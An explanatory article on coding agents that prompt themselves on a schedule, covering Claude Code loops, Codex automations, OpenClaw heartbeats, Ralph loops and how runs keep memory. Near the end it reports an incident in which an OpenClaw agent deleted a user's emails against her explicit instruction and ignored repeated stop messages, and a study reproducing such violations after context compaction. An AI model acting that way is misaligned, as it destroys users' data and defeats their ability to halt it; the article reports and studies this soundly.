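# Coding agents that prompt themselves on a schedule, and the risks of running them with no human present

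## What does it mean for a coding agent to prompt itself on a schedule?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses other tools to complete a task. Usually a person starts each piece of work by typing a request, or prompt. Since early 2026, the leading products have also offered scheduled self-prompting, in which a user stores a prompt and the software sends it to the agent at set times. This allows the agent to maintain a software project overnight, but it also means that the agent may change files, answer colleagues and run up costs while nobody is watching.

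Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to the company's coding tool Claude Code, gives the example of a user typing "/loop 5m check my PR, address review comments, and fix failing CI". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is added to the project. CI, or continuous integration, is the builds and tests that start automatically for each proposed change.

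Suppose a developer opens a pull request at eleven at night, types that command and goes to bed with the computer on. Five minutes later the software sends the agent the stored sentence. The agent looks up the pull request, sees that the tests are still running and stops. At about two, a colleague in another time zone asks for a clearer error message. The next time the sentence arrives, the agent finds the comment, edits the file, runs the tests and, if its permissions allow, uploads a new version. The new version breaks a different test, so five minutes later the agent reads the failure log and fixes the problem. By seven in the morning the software may have sent the sentence 96 times, although the developer typed it only once.

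In this example, Claude Code is the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, memory and timer. Other harnesses include OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people reach through chat apps. The messages all arrive in one session, a continuing conversation between the agent and the harness that keeps its history. Each message starts a run, which lasts until the agent's final reply. Whatever starts a run is its trigger. The trigger in this example is a clock, but it can also be a person or an event.

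Two limits apply to every run. The first is the context window, which holds the text the model can take into account at once and fills up as a session grows. In March 2026 Anthropic made a window of one million tokens (fragments of words) the default for one of its models on the larger Claude Code plans, but a night of test logs uses up a lot of that space. The second is the sandbox, which restricts the files, commands and network addresses the agent can reach. When the Codex app launched, its agents could by default edit only the folder or branch they were working in, and had to ask permission to run commands that needed network access (OpenAI, *Introducing the Codex app*, 2026). A run is unattended when nobody is watching it or available to answer such a request.

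"Prompts itself" slightly overstates the agent's role in the pull request example, since a human wrote the prompt and chose the interval. But the user can specify less. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, if the user gives no interval, the agent picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run. If the user also gives no prompt, the agent gets a built-in one, which tells it to continue unfinished work, look after the current pull request and, if nothing else is pending, look for bugs or simplify code. Codex can go further and schedule future work for itself, potentially across days or weeks, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). Even then, the model does nothing until the harness sends it the stored text.

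### Three things called a loop

Developers call this arrangement a loop, which causes some confusion. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) separates three senses of the word. The oldest is the programming loop, an instruction that makes a computer repeat some lines of code. The second is the agent's inner cycle, in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call until it judges the task done. Every agent has this cycle, including one that a person prompts by hand. The newest is the arrangement around the harness, which determines when the agent starts again, what counts as finished and when control returns to a human.

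In the pull request example, a single run may repeat the inner cycle dozens of times, while the outer cycle produces the 96 runs. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes the outer cycle from a developer's side. A machine takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops, and the harness then determines whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the harness may continue the same session with another message, start a new session or pass the task to another machine. Anthropic uses the word "loop" more loosely than Macedo does. Its definition, "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met", also covers the inner cycle of a request typed by hand.

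Outer loops differ in what starts the next run:

| What starts the next run | Example | What ends the series |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | Check a pull request every five minutes | The work is complete, or someone cancels |
| An event | Review each pull request when a developer opens it | Someone switches the arrangement off |
| The end of the previous run | Improve a web page until its quality score reaches 90 | The goal, or a maximum number of tries |

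The discussion below covers timer-driven runs, which, unlike the other two kinds, start whether or not anything has changed. Many of them will therefore find nothing to do, and a comment that arrives just after one run has to wait for the next. An event-driven run starts only when something happens, and a back-to-back run starts as soon as the previous one ends, to continue unfinished work. OpenAI demonstrated the back-to-back kind when it launched the Codex app. Codex built a racing game from one initial prompt, then kept working on it as the company fed it more prompts picked at random from a list of ten generic ones, using more than seven million tokens in total.

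In practice people mix the three. The same stored instruction can often run on a timer or in response to an event, and a timed run can contain several back-to-back attempts at one bug. The differences between the three also limit how far evidence about one applies to another. An experiment on back-to-back runs can show what happens when an agent works for hours with no person present, but we can learn little from it about an agent that checks the same quiet project every half hour for a month.

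Macedo also distinguishes a loop from a bare scheduled prompt, and considers a loop worth building only if the result of one run changes what the agent does in the next. A weekly summary of new files would fail this test, but the agent would still be prompting itself on a schedule with no human present, so the distinction matters more for design than for risk.

### From continuous mode to "loop engineering"

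Agents worked without human approval before they ran on a schedule. By 16 April 2023, the date on a demonstration in its code repository, the program AutoGPT was using GPT-4 to choose and carry out one step after another towards a goal. In continuous mode, it did not ask the user to authorise the steps. Its developers recommended against using this mode and warned that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Continuous mode did not run on a schedule, but the warning would also apply to many later tools that do.

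In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published the Ralph loop, a very short script that hands a coding agent the same prompt again each time it finishes. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) recalls Huntley showing it to about fifteen people on 19 June 2025, and dates Anthropic's own plugin for it to December of that year. By then developers were leaving such loops running overnight. In *Ship Features in Your Sleep with Ralph Loops*, Hansen reports building two full apps over one weekend with very little hands-on work. The same article says that Hansen's employer does not use the technique for production features. The loop had no timer, so users who wanted scheduled runs had to add one.

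OpenClaw had a timer almost from the beginning. Simon Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its version history and found that it began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It took its present name on 30 January 2026, around the time it became well known. The project was also once called Moltbot, and an entry of 27 November in Moltbot's *Changelog* (2025) already describes a heartbeat, a recurring run that asks the agent to check whether anything needs attention. The default interval was ten minutes. If the agent replied with exactly "HEARTBEAT_OK", the software logged the reply and sent the user nothing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation still describes periodic turns of this kind in the user's main session.

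The two large vendors followed within a few months. OpenAI released the Codex app on 2 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). The app included Automations, which run stored instructions on a schedule and queue the results for review. On 7 March Anthropic added the /loop command to Claude Code, and three days later it added a setting that stops all scheduled jobs at once. At first a recurring job deleted itself after three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. By November the limit in Anthropic's documentation was seven days.

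All of this depended on the user's computer staying on. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), dated 14 April, announced routines that run on the company's own servers, so the computer no longer had to stay on. A routine can start on a schedule, on a request from another program or on an event in the code-hosting service GitHub. Two days later, OpenAI released an update that lets Codex schedule its own future work.

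Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* traces one slogan about loops to a 2 June interview with Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, and another to a 7 June post by Peter Steinberger, the developer behind OpenClaw. Cherny had stopped prompting Claude and used loops to do it instead, saying "My job is to write loops." Steinberger told developers that they "should be designing loops that prompt your agents", and called this a monthly reminder, so the idea was evidently not new to Steinberger's readers. On the same day as Steinberger's post, Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, named the practice and listed its parts, starting with scheduled automations. Osmani was interested but also sceptical, and warned that "a loop running unattended is also a loop making mistakes unattended". Macedo, writing after the initial excitement, regards a loop as a repeated prompt with scaffolding around it, and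 rejects the stronger claim that prompting is over.

### Why people schedule agents, and how many do

Much of software maintenance is waiting for something and then reacting to it. A build may take forty minutes, a reviewer may reply after dinner, or a user in another country may report a bug at four in the morning. An ordinary agent then has to wait for somebody to come back and ask for the next step. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) presents removing that wait as the main attraction. Anthropic's guide similarly describes a simple approach to outside systems, which is to check them at regular intervals and respond to whatever has changed.

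Other work repeats in the same form with new inputs. When OpenAI launched the Codex app, it said its own uses included sorting reported issues daily, summarizing failed tests and writing briefings on new releases. Early users of Anthropic's routines had agents label new issues every night, or review the week's merged changes and propose corrections to outdated documentation. These tasks are not especially hard, but busy teams tend to postpone them, and a timer starts them without anyone having to remember.

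A schedule can also keep the amount of work manageable. Dex once let a Ralph loop tidy a messy codebase for six hours. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but the pull request soon conflicted with other people's changes and nobody merged it. Dex's team now runs these loops once a night and merges a small improvement each morning. Running them back to back would produce far more code than the team could absorb.

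Models have also improved since AutoGPT, which makes a night of unattended work more plausible. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That rate still leaves many failures for someone to find in the morning, and it does not translate directly to real projects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its test tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code.

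Convenience probably explains some of the timing. Developers could always run an agent with cron, the standard scheduling program on Unix computers, and some did, but they had to write and maintain the scripts themselves. Osmani observes that the pieces now come inside the products. Macedo notes that no public study has measured the return on the practice for a solo developer.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people schedule their agents, and the available figures measure other things. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly Codex users by June 2026, but that total does not separate scheduled use from use by someone typing prompts. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but all of them were interactive. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this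 time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated at least one task worth more than eight hours of human work. A model estimated those hours, the sample included only users who had opted to share their data, and a person may still have been present during a long task.

Public code shows the results of agents' work more clearly than what triggered it. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent pull requests on GitHub, with data to 1 December, and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of them. The closest thing to a count of triggers is Macedo's reading of fifty published loop designs, of which 12% start on a schedule and 78% by hand. A catalogue of designs is a poor guide to what people run, and this one dates from mid-2026, when the scheduling features were only a few months old. Still, it suggests that most people who wrote and shared loops then started them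 by hand.

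## How do today's tools schedule and carry out these runs?

The model does nothing until the harness sends it text, so ordinary software has to store the prompts and send each one at its scheduled time. Products differ in where that software runs, how often it may send a prompt, and how it handles times it missed. These differences determine whether an agent still runs overnight and how many times a forgotten prompt will run.

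The command from the pull request example, "/loop 5m check my PR, address review comments, and fix failing CI", involves most of the important steps in scheduling and carrying out a run. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation describes these steps in detail.

### From "5m" to a run

The agent takes the interval, "5m", from the front of the command and converts it to a cron expression, the notation the Unix scheduler cron uses for recurring times. The expression's five fields are minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk means every value, and a slash sets a step size, so "5m" becomes `*/5 * * * *`, or every five minutes. Similarly, `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 a.m. on weekdays.

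Cron notation specifies clock times, so it can't express every interval. An expression for every seventh minute, for example, would start runs at 0, 7, 14 and so on up to 56 minutes past the hour, then again at the top of the next hour, only four minutes later. If a user asks for seven or ninety minutes, Claude Code rounds to the nearest interval that fits and tells the user which one it picked. It also rounds seconds up to whole minutes, because cron's smallest unit is one minute.

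The agent then creates the job with a tool that takes the expression, the prompt and a setting for whether the job repeats. Each job gets an eight-character identifier, which the agent can use to cancel it. The stored prompt can call a skill, a saved set of instructions, as in "/loop 20m /review-pr 1234". But unlike a typed prompt, it can't run built-in commands, such as those for changing the model or the permission settings. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, an October version of the same documentation, these commands reach the agent as plain text and have no effect.

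Once a second, the scheduler looks for jobs that are due and queues them at low priority. It sends a prompt only when the agent is idle. If the colleague's comment at two o'clock leads to a long repair and the agent works from 2:05 until 2:22, it is busy at 2:10, 2:15 and 2:20. The harness sends one prompt when the agent finishes, rather than three, and then returns to the schedule. The 96 messages in the original example are therefore roughly the most that eight hours allow, and a night with substantial work would have fewer.

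Merging missed times makes sense for this kind of check, because three late requests to look at the same pull request are no more useful than one. It also means a slow run delays the next one instead of overlapping with it, so two runs of the same loop never edit the same files at once.

Claude Code also delays most jobs on purpose, so that many users' jobs don't all call Anthropic's servers at the same moment, such as on the hour. A recurring job starts late by up to half the gap to its next run, with a maximum of 30 minutes. A ten-minute loop can be up to five minutes late, and an hourly one up to 30 minutes. If the runs are evenly spaced, the delay is the same every time. One-off reminders set for the hour or half hour run up to 90 seconds early instead.

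The loop in the example is an exception because a delay would make it more expensive. A prompt cache stores text that the model has already processed, so the next request in the same conversation costs less. If the cache lasts five minutes, a run that starts five minutes after the previous one is just too late to use it. Claude Code therefore adds no delay to five-minute jobs and starts each run 15 seconds sooner. The October documentation did not yet include this exception, so under its rules the loop could have started up to two and a half minutes late.

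The job runs one last time seven days after it was created, then deletes itself. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. The limit was originally three days, so the maximum for a loop that runs every five minutes has risen from 864 runs to 2,016.

It is less clear what ends the loop before then. Anthropic's guide to loops lists a merged pull request among the things that can stop a timed loop. According to the October documentation, however, a loop on a fixed interval continues until the user cancels it or the seven days are up. Both can be true, because the agent has a tool for deleting jobs and could use it after a merge. But the scheduler doesn't check whether a pull request has merged, and the sentence in the example doesn't tell the agent to stop. If neither the agent nor the user cancels the job, the agent will keep checking the merged pull request every five minutes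 for the rest of the seven days.

### When the agent picks the interval

If the user leaves out "5m", the agent chooses each delay based on what it has just found. It waits briefly while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. The harness prints each delay and the agent's reason for it, so a developer can review them in the morning. On a quiet night, an agent that always chose the maximum delay of one hour would run about eight times in eight hours, instead of 96 times at five-minute intervals.

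The agent can also end the loop with a stop option in the tool that sets the next wake-up. This option cancels any pending wake-up, and the agent is meant to use it when the task is complete. If a run ends and the agent has neither set a wake-up nor stopped the loop, the harness schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later. If the agent doesn't set a new time during that run either, the loop ends.

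A fixed loop runs until someone stops it or it reaches the seven-day limit, while a self-paced loop also ends if the agent doesn't renew it. The self-paced loop is therefore less likely to produce a week of pointless runs if the user forgets about it, but it can end too early if the agent wrongly concludes that the work is complete. A user who is present can stop a self-paced loop by pressing Escape while it waits, but this doesn't cancel jobs the user set up by asking in ordinary language.

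Sometimes the agent can avoid polling (repeated checking). Where Claude Code's Monitor tool is available, the agent may start a background script that passes on each new line of output as it appears. Anthropic says this often uses fewer tokens and responds faster than repeating a prompt.

If a user types "/loop" with nothing after it, the agent runs the built-in maintenance prompt at an interval it chooses itself. The prompt's pull request work includes dealing with merge conflicts. Under Anthropic's two restrictions, the agent doesn't start new initiatives outside the prompt's list of tasks, and it takes irreversible actions, such as pushing code or deleting something, only when they continue something the conversation has already authorised. The second restriction leaves much to interpretation. If the developer approved one upload at eleven, the agent has to decide alone at three whether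 another upload counts as a continuation.

Users can replace the built-in prompt with a file named loop.md in the .claude folder of either the project or their home directory. If both files exist, the project's file takes precedence. Anthropic's sample file asks the agent to check a release pull request, make a minimal fix if the tests fail, respond to new comments and, if everything is quiet, report that in one line. Edits take effect on the next run, without restarting the loop. Claude Code ignores the file when the user types a prompt after the command, and cuts off anything beyond 25,000 bytes.

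### What has to stay switched on

A /loop job runs in a Claude Code session on the user's computer and needs both the computer and that session to keep running. Closing the terminal stops the job unless the user has moved the session to the background. When the user resumes a closed session, Claude Code restores unexpired jobs on a fixed schedule, but not self-paced loops, and skips the runs that were missed. In April 2026, no loop survived a restart, according to a comparison Anthropic published at the time.

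Claude Code's desktop app offers a second kind of schedule, which doesn't need an open session. The app checks for due tasks every minute and starts each run in a new session, a few minutes after the scheduled time. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, the app must be open and the computer awake for a task to run. A setting keeps an idle computer awake, but closing a laptop's lid still puts it to sleep.

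Desktop tasks handle missed runs differently from session loops. When the computer wakes, the app checks the last seven days and, for each task that missed a run, starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time, so a daily task that missed six days runs only once. Anthropic warns that a 9 a.m. review may run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day, and suggests adding a condition to the prompt, such as skipping the review after 5 p.m.

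The form for creating a desktop task rejects schedules that run more than once an hour. Users can set more frequent runs by asking the agent, for example, to run the tests every 30 minutes. The October documentation gives one minute as the shortest interval. A task can also change its own schedule or prompt if the user approves.

Anthropic's routines don't depend on the user's computer. The company's November 2026 documentation now calls them cloud scheduled tasks and still describes them as a research preview. The old name still appears in the web address and some menus. An organisation can also run the tasks on its own servers. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the code.

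The shortest interval in the cloud is one hour, so the five-minute loop cannot move there unchanged. On an hourly schedule, a comment posted at two o'clock might wait until nearly three. Users who want a faster response can attach a GitHub trigger. Each update to a pull request then starts its own session, whereas a session loop handles updates one after another in the same conversation.

Moving a schedule to the cloud can also change when it runs. A /loop job scheduled with `0 9 * * 1-5` runs at 9 a.m. in the user's time zone, but a cloud task with the same expression runs at 9 a.m. UTC, which is 4 or 5 a.m. in New York. This affects only custom expressions, because preset schedules convert times automatically. Runs scheduled exactly on the hour can also start several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests choosing a time such as 9:07.

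A recurring cloud task has no seven-day expiry and normally runs until someone turns it off. If the user's GitHub connection lapses, the task skips its runs. It resumes automatically if the user reconnects within 72 hours and otherwise turns itself off. When an account reaches its usage limit, the service rejects further runs until the limit resets, unless the organisation has agreed to pay for extra use.

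These rules changed within six months. In May, Anthropic described a daily cap on runs per account and said that runs had no approval prompts. By November, the documentation described separate hourly limits for each way of starting a run, and said that some actions could make a run pause until a person responded.

### Codex and its two kinds of automation

OpenAI's Codex has two kinds of scheduled automation, which differ in whether the next run needs the earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, a standalone automation starts afresh each time and puts its findings in an inbox named Triage. Codex archives runs with nothing to report. A thread automation sends its prompt to the same conversation each time. Thread automations accept intervals in minutes as well as daily and weekly times, and standalone ones also accept cron expressions.

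The thread version suits work on a pull request. jxnl.co's *Two kinds of scheduled work in Codex* (2026), which uses the names Scheduled Tasks and Scheduled Messages, gives almost the same example as Anthropic. The agent checks a pull request every 30 minutes, responds to comments and keeps the tests passing, but the prompt also says "Stop when the PR merges." This matters because OpenAI's documentation mentions no automatic expiry. It tells users to specify in the prompt how the agent should recognise something worth reporting, and when it should stop or ask for input. The scheduler doesn't enforce such a stopping rule, so the loop ends only if the model applies the rule correctly.

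Codex automations that work on a project also need the app to be running and the project to be on the computer's disk. Vaughan (2026), in *Thread Automations vs Claude Code Routines*, contrasts them with Anthropic's cloud routines. A Codex thread keeps its conversation but depends on the desktop app, while a routine runs without the user's computer but starts fresh each time. *Codex Automations for Long-Running Tasks* (2026) therefore warns against thinking of automations as "an always-on background agent".

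ChatGPT's scheduled tasks are a separate feature from these, despite the similar name. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gave a maximum frequency of once an hour on paid plans and once a day on the free one. The cap on active tasks ranged from three to fifteen, depending on the plan. Tasks that respond to events, including pull request activity on GitHub, could run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. ChatGPT may pause inactive tasks. The page states that Codex has its own automations, so we can't infer from these limits how often a Codex automation can run.

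Developers can also leave scheduling to another service and use the harness only to carry out the run. The usual choice is GitHub Actions, which runs scripts on a schedule or in response to events in a repository. Anthropic recommends it as one of the options for unattended work. For Codex, *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a command that takes one prompt, does the work and exits with a code the calling script can use to check whether it succeeded. Any rules about missed runs or expiry have to come from the outside service.

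### How OpenClaw retired its heartbeat file

OpenClaw's scheduler runs inside the Gateway, the program that connects the agent to chat apps. The Gateway must be running for any schedule to work, according to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation. The Gateway keeps the jobs in a database, so a restart doesn't erase them. The April documentation lists three ways to schedule a job: once at a set time, at a fixed interval or by a cron expression. To spread the load, the scheduler starts some hourly jobs up to five minutes late.

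After a restart, OpenClaw attempts some of the jobs it missed. In OpenClaw's code from April, langcraft-flux found a limit of five such jobs per restart, with pauses between them. By June, OpenClaw's documentation described postponing overdue jobs that run in a separate session, so that they wouldn't slow reconnection to chat apps.

Until the autumn, the heartbeat was separate from this scheduler. According to OpenClaw's documentation in July, the Gateway sent a standard prompt to the agent's main conversation every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who logged in with certain Anthropic credentials. The prompt told the agent to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly, without reviving tasks from earlier chats. The file was a checklist of items such as a quick look at the inbox or a note about blocked tasks. The Gateway discarded a "HEARTBEAT_OK" reply if the rest of the message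 was no longer than 300 characters.

To prevent pointless runs, the Gateway skipped the heartbeat if HEARTBEAT.md contained only headings or blank lines, if the time fell outside the hours the user had set, or if other scheduled work was in progress. If the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do. Users could also use the file as a second, smaller scheduler by listing tasks with an interval for each, such as checking email every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours.

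OpenClaw removed the duplication in stages. In September, OpenClaw told users in its documentation to run Doctor, a repair command, to turn the listed tasks into ordinary scheduled jobs. By November, the *Heartbeat migration* had retired the whole mechanism. The Gateway no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. Doctor copies the old checklist into a job, archives the file and keeps the run history. The checklist is now stored in the job's "scratch", a private note in the database that the agent can read and update during a run. A new installation gets one such job, "Proactive check", which by default runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation when the agent is idle. When there is nothing to report, the agent now replies "NO_REPLY".

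Users can now give each check its own schedule, prompt and model, look at its history, or disable it without affecting the others. If they delete the default check, later updates don't bring it back. But the migration removed two protections. The old heartbeat suppressed duplicate messages and skipped a run if there was nowhere to send the result. Without these protections, an agent may send the same update repeatedly, and users may pay for runs whose results are never delivered. Doctor also drops a job's chosen model if the agent's settings don't permit it, and the job then uses the normal one. A user who had chosen a cheap model for frequent checks could therefore end up paying more.

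Many guides to OpenClaw predate the change, so a user who follows one may create a new HEARTBEAT.md. Doctor reports that the file exists but doesn't read it. If the user writes "stop answering emails" there, the agent will never receive the instruction, and the scheduled job will keep running as before.

Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, keeps the heartbeat as a separate feature. In November 2026, Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* described one recurring prompt per conversation, with a minimum interval of 60 seconds. As in Claude Code, the prompt waits until the agent is idle, and it runs only once if several scheduled times were missed. Unlike a self-paced loop in Claude Code, the heartbeat survives a restart. To avoid busywork, its prompt also tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. Hermes has a separate cron scheduler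 for jobs that don't need the conversation.

### Intervals and expiry compared

For someone who forgets a schedule, the most important difference between the tools is probably whether it expires. Claude Code's session loops end within a week. An OpenClaw check set for every 30 minutes runs 1,440 times in 30 days, and the documentation mentions no end date. The table gives the date of each tool's documentation.

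| Tool | Documentation | What starts a run | Shortest interval | Where it runs | After a restart | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code /loop, fixed | Anthropic, November 2026 | Clock | 1 minute | Session on the user's computer | Returns when the user resumes the session | 7 days |
| Claude Code /loop, self-paced | Anthropic, November 2026 | Delay chosen by the agent | 1 minute | Session on the user's computer | Does not return | 7 days, or when the agent ends it |
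| Claude Code desktop task | Anthropic, November 2026; Anthropic, October 2026 | Clock | 1 hour in the form, 1 minute on request | Desktop app on the user's computer | Continues, with one catch-up run | None mentioned |
| Claude Code cloud task | Anthropic, November 2026 | Clock, GitHub event or request from another program | 1 hour | Anthropic's or the organisation's servers | Does not depend on the user's computer | None for recurring tasks |
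| Codex standalone automation | OpenAI, May 2026 | Clock | Not specified | Codex app on the user's computer | Not specified | None mentioned |
| Codex thread automation | OpenAI, May 2026 | Clock | Intervals in minutes | Codex app on the user's computer | Not specified | None mentioned |
| OpenClaw scheduled job | OpenClaw, November 2026; OpenClaw, July 2026 | Clock | Not specified; default check every 30 minutes | Computer running the Gateway | Continues | None mentioned for recurring jobs |
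| Hermes heartbeat | Nous Research, November 2026 | Clock | 60 seconds | Computer running Hermes | Continues | None; the user clears it |

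## What does each run remember from the one before?

A language model retains nothing between runs. To use anything from an earlier run, the agent must either look it up or receive it in the text the harness sends. Today's tools handle this in two ways. In a shared-session run, the harness adds the stored prompt to an existing conversation, so the agent sees the earlier messages, replies and command output. In a fresh-start run, the conversation starts empty, so the agent has only the stored prompt, the repository with its version history, and any notes that earlier runs saved.

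Claude Code's /loop, Codex's thread automations and OpenClaw's default check use a shared session. Claude Code's desktop and cloud tasks and Codex's standalone automations start a new session for each run. In November 2026, OpenClaw also documented an intermediate option called "current", which runs a job separately but gives it limited context from the conversation where the user created it.

### A nightly check that must not repeat a rejected proposal

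Suppose an agent checks every night for newer versions of a project's dependencies (the outside libraries the project uses) and opens a pull request for each upgrade. On Monday night it proposes version 5 of a database library. On Tuesday morning a maintainer closes the pull request and comments that version 5 doesn't work with the company's servers. On Tuesday night the agent should leave that library alone.

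In a fresh-start run, an agent that looked only at the files would propose the upgrade again. The project still uses version 4, version 5 is still available, and the main branch's history doesn't include the unmerged change. GitHub keeps the closed pull request, but the agent finds it only if it searches. The developer can add that search to the prompt, or have each run write refused upgrades to a file that the next run reads first.

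In a shared session, the agent can see that it proposed version 5 on Monday, so it is less likely to propose that version again. But the maintainer wrote the refusal on GitHub after the run had ended, so it isn't in the conversation and the agent still has to look it up. The shared session helps more if the developer explains the decision in the conversation, for instance by saying that the servers will be replaced in March. The agent can then apply the same reasoning to a related library.

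| Where the refusal is recorded | Shared session | Shared session after compaction | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message in the conversation | Visible | Visible only if the summary includes it | Not visible |
| The stored prompt | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| A file the prompt tells the agent to read | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| A comment on the closed pull request | Only if the agent looks it up | Only if the agent looks it up | Only if the agent looks it up |

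The third column covers compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. A shared session will reach that point if it runs long enough.

A conversation carried from run to run also becomes more expensive as it grows. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch and found that the models re-read about 39 to 49 tokens of history for every token of new text. A prompt cache makes this re-reading cheap during continuous work, but if the cache lasts only minutes, a nightly run has to start by processing the whole conversation at full price. Starting fresh also costs money, because the agent must read the same instructions and explore the same code every time.

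### The Ralph loop and Anthropic's plugin

The Ralph loop is the simplest version of the fresh-start design. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives it as one line of shell script: `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`. With the prompts from that article, each cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. The script starts the agent with an empty conversation and passes it the contents of PROMPT.md.
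2. The agent reads the project's specifications and a file named fix_plan.md, which lists unfinished work in order of priority.
3. It picks the most important item and searches the code to check that the feature doesn't already exist.
4. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part of the program.
5. If the tests pass, it updates the plan, saves the change in the version-control system git with a description, and uploads it.
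6. The agent exits, its conversation is gone, and the script starts again with the same prompt file.

Huntley limits each cycle to one item because results get worse as the context window fills up. At the time, Huntley counted on about 170,000 usable tokens. Reloading the specifications every cycle is wasteful, as Huntley admits, but it means the agent always begins with the same goal.

The agent's reasoning is lost when the conversation ends, so Huntley asks the agent to write down why each test exists. A later run can then judge whether to change or delete the test. Hansen uses two files to carry information between runs. One lists the planned features and marks each as failing until it meets its acceptance criteria. The other is a log with a section of "learnings", such as which library the project uses for a certain data type.

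This works well for small, new projects. In codecentric's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop* (2026), a developer describes building a web app for browsing and voting on quotes in 16 runs, which took about four hours and cost around 70 euros. Hansen would hesitate to use the technique on a large, established codebase because many of its conventions are hard to capture in a prompt. A fresh-start run can't follow a convention that nobody wrote down.

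Anthropic's plugin uses Ralph's name but has a different design. It keeps the work going inside one session with a stop hook, a script that the harness runs when the agent tries to finish. When the context window fills up, the plugin relies on compaction. Dex objected that the point of Ralph was to divide work into small pieces with independent context windows, not to "run forever". Dex also had practical complaints, including that deleting the plugin's state file too early broke Claude Code in that repository.

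Huntley's article links to a video about the plugin, *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)*. According to notes on the video, Huntley and Dex argue that a summary can omit specifications, goals or the fact that a task is complete. The context window may then contain two or three goals, some already achieved, and the model confuses what is done with what isn't. Huntley added in *everything is a ralph loop* (January 2026) that a developer can also run the technique by hand, pausing before each new cycle. So Huntley treats the fresh context as essential and automation as optional.

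Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply, but there is a reasonable case for its design. An agent that stays in one session doesn't have to rediscover the project each time, and it doesn't depend on the previous session having left good notes. Better models may also have made the reset less important. According to the software company LinearB, Dex thinks models such as Opus 4.5 let more people get acceptable results with less technique, but that expert users still benefit from resetting the context deliberately. Anthropic now offers both designs.

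Much of the disagreement comes down to what compaction leaves out.

### When compaction drops a restriction

The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. After trying OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox, Yue asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

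Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports "hundreds", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. The compaction explanation comes from Yue.

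Yue gave the instruction personally and was exchanging messages with the agent while it worked, and none of these accounts mentions a heartbeat or other scheduled run. The incident is therefore direct evidence about long shared sessions but only indirect evidence about schedules. Still, a timer that keeps adding runs to one conversation will fill the context window in the same way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in an experiment, described in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and the same restriction, let the conversation grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it, and sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the restriction (37%), compared with two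 of the 25 where the summary kept it.

They also tested other kinds of restriction, and the compaction methods they tried kept only 17% on average. The most relevant test for coding agents used 126 restrictions that people had written in real GitHub issues, and records of agents resolving those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these restrictions. The methods kept many more in short conversations, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one dataset. Marking a restriction as important, or repeating it, helped only somewhat.

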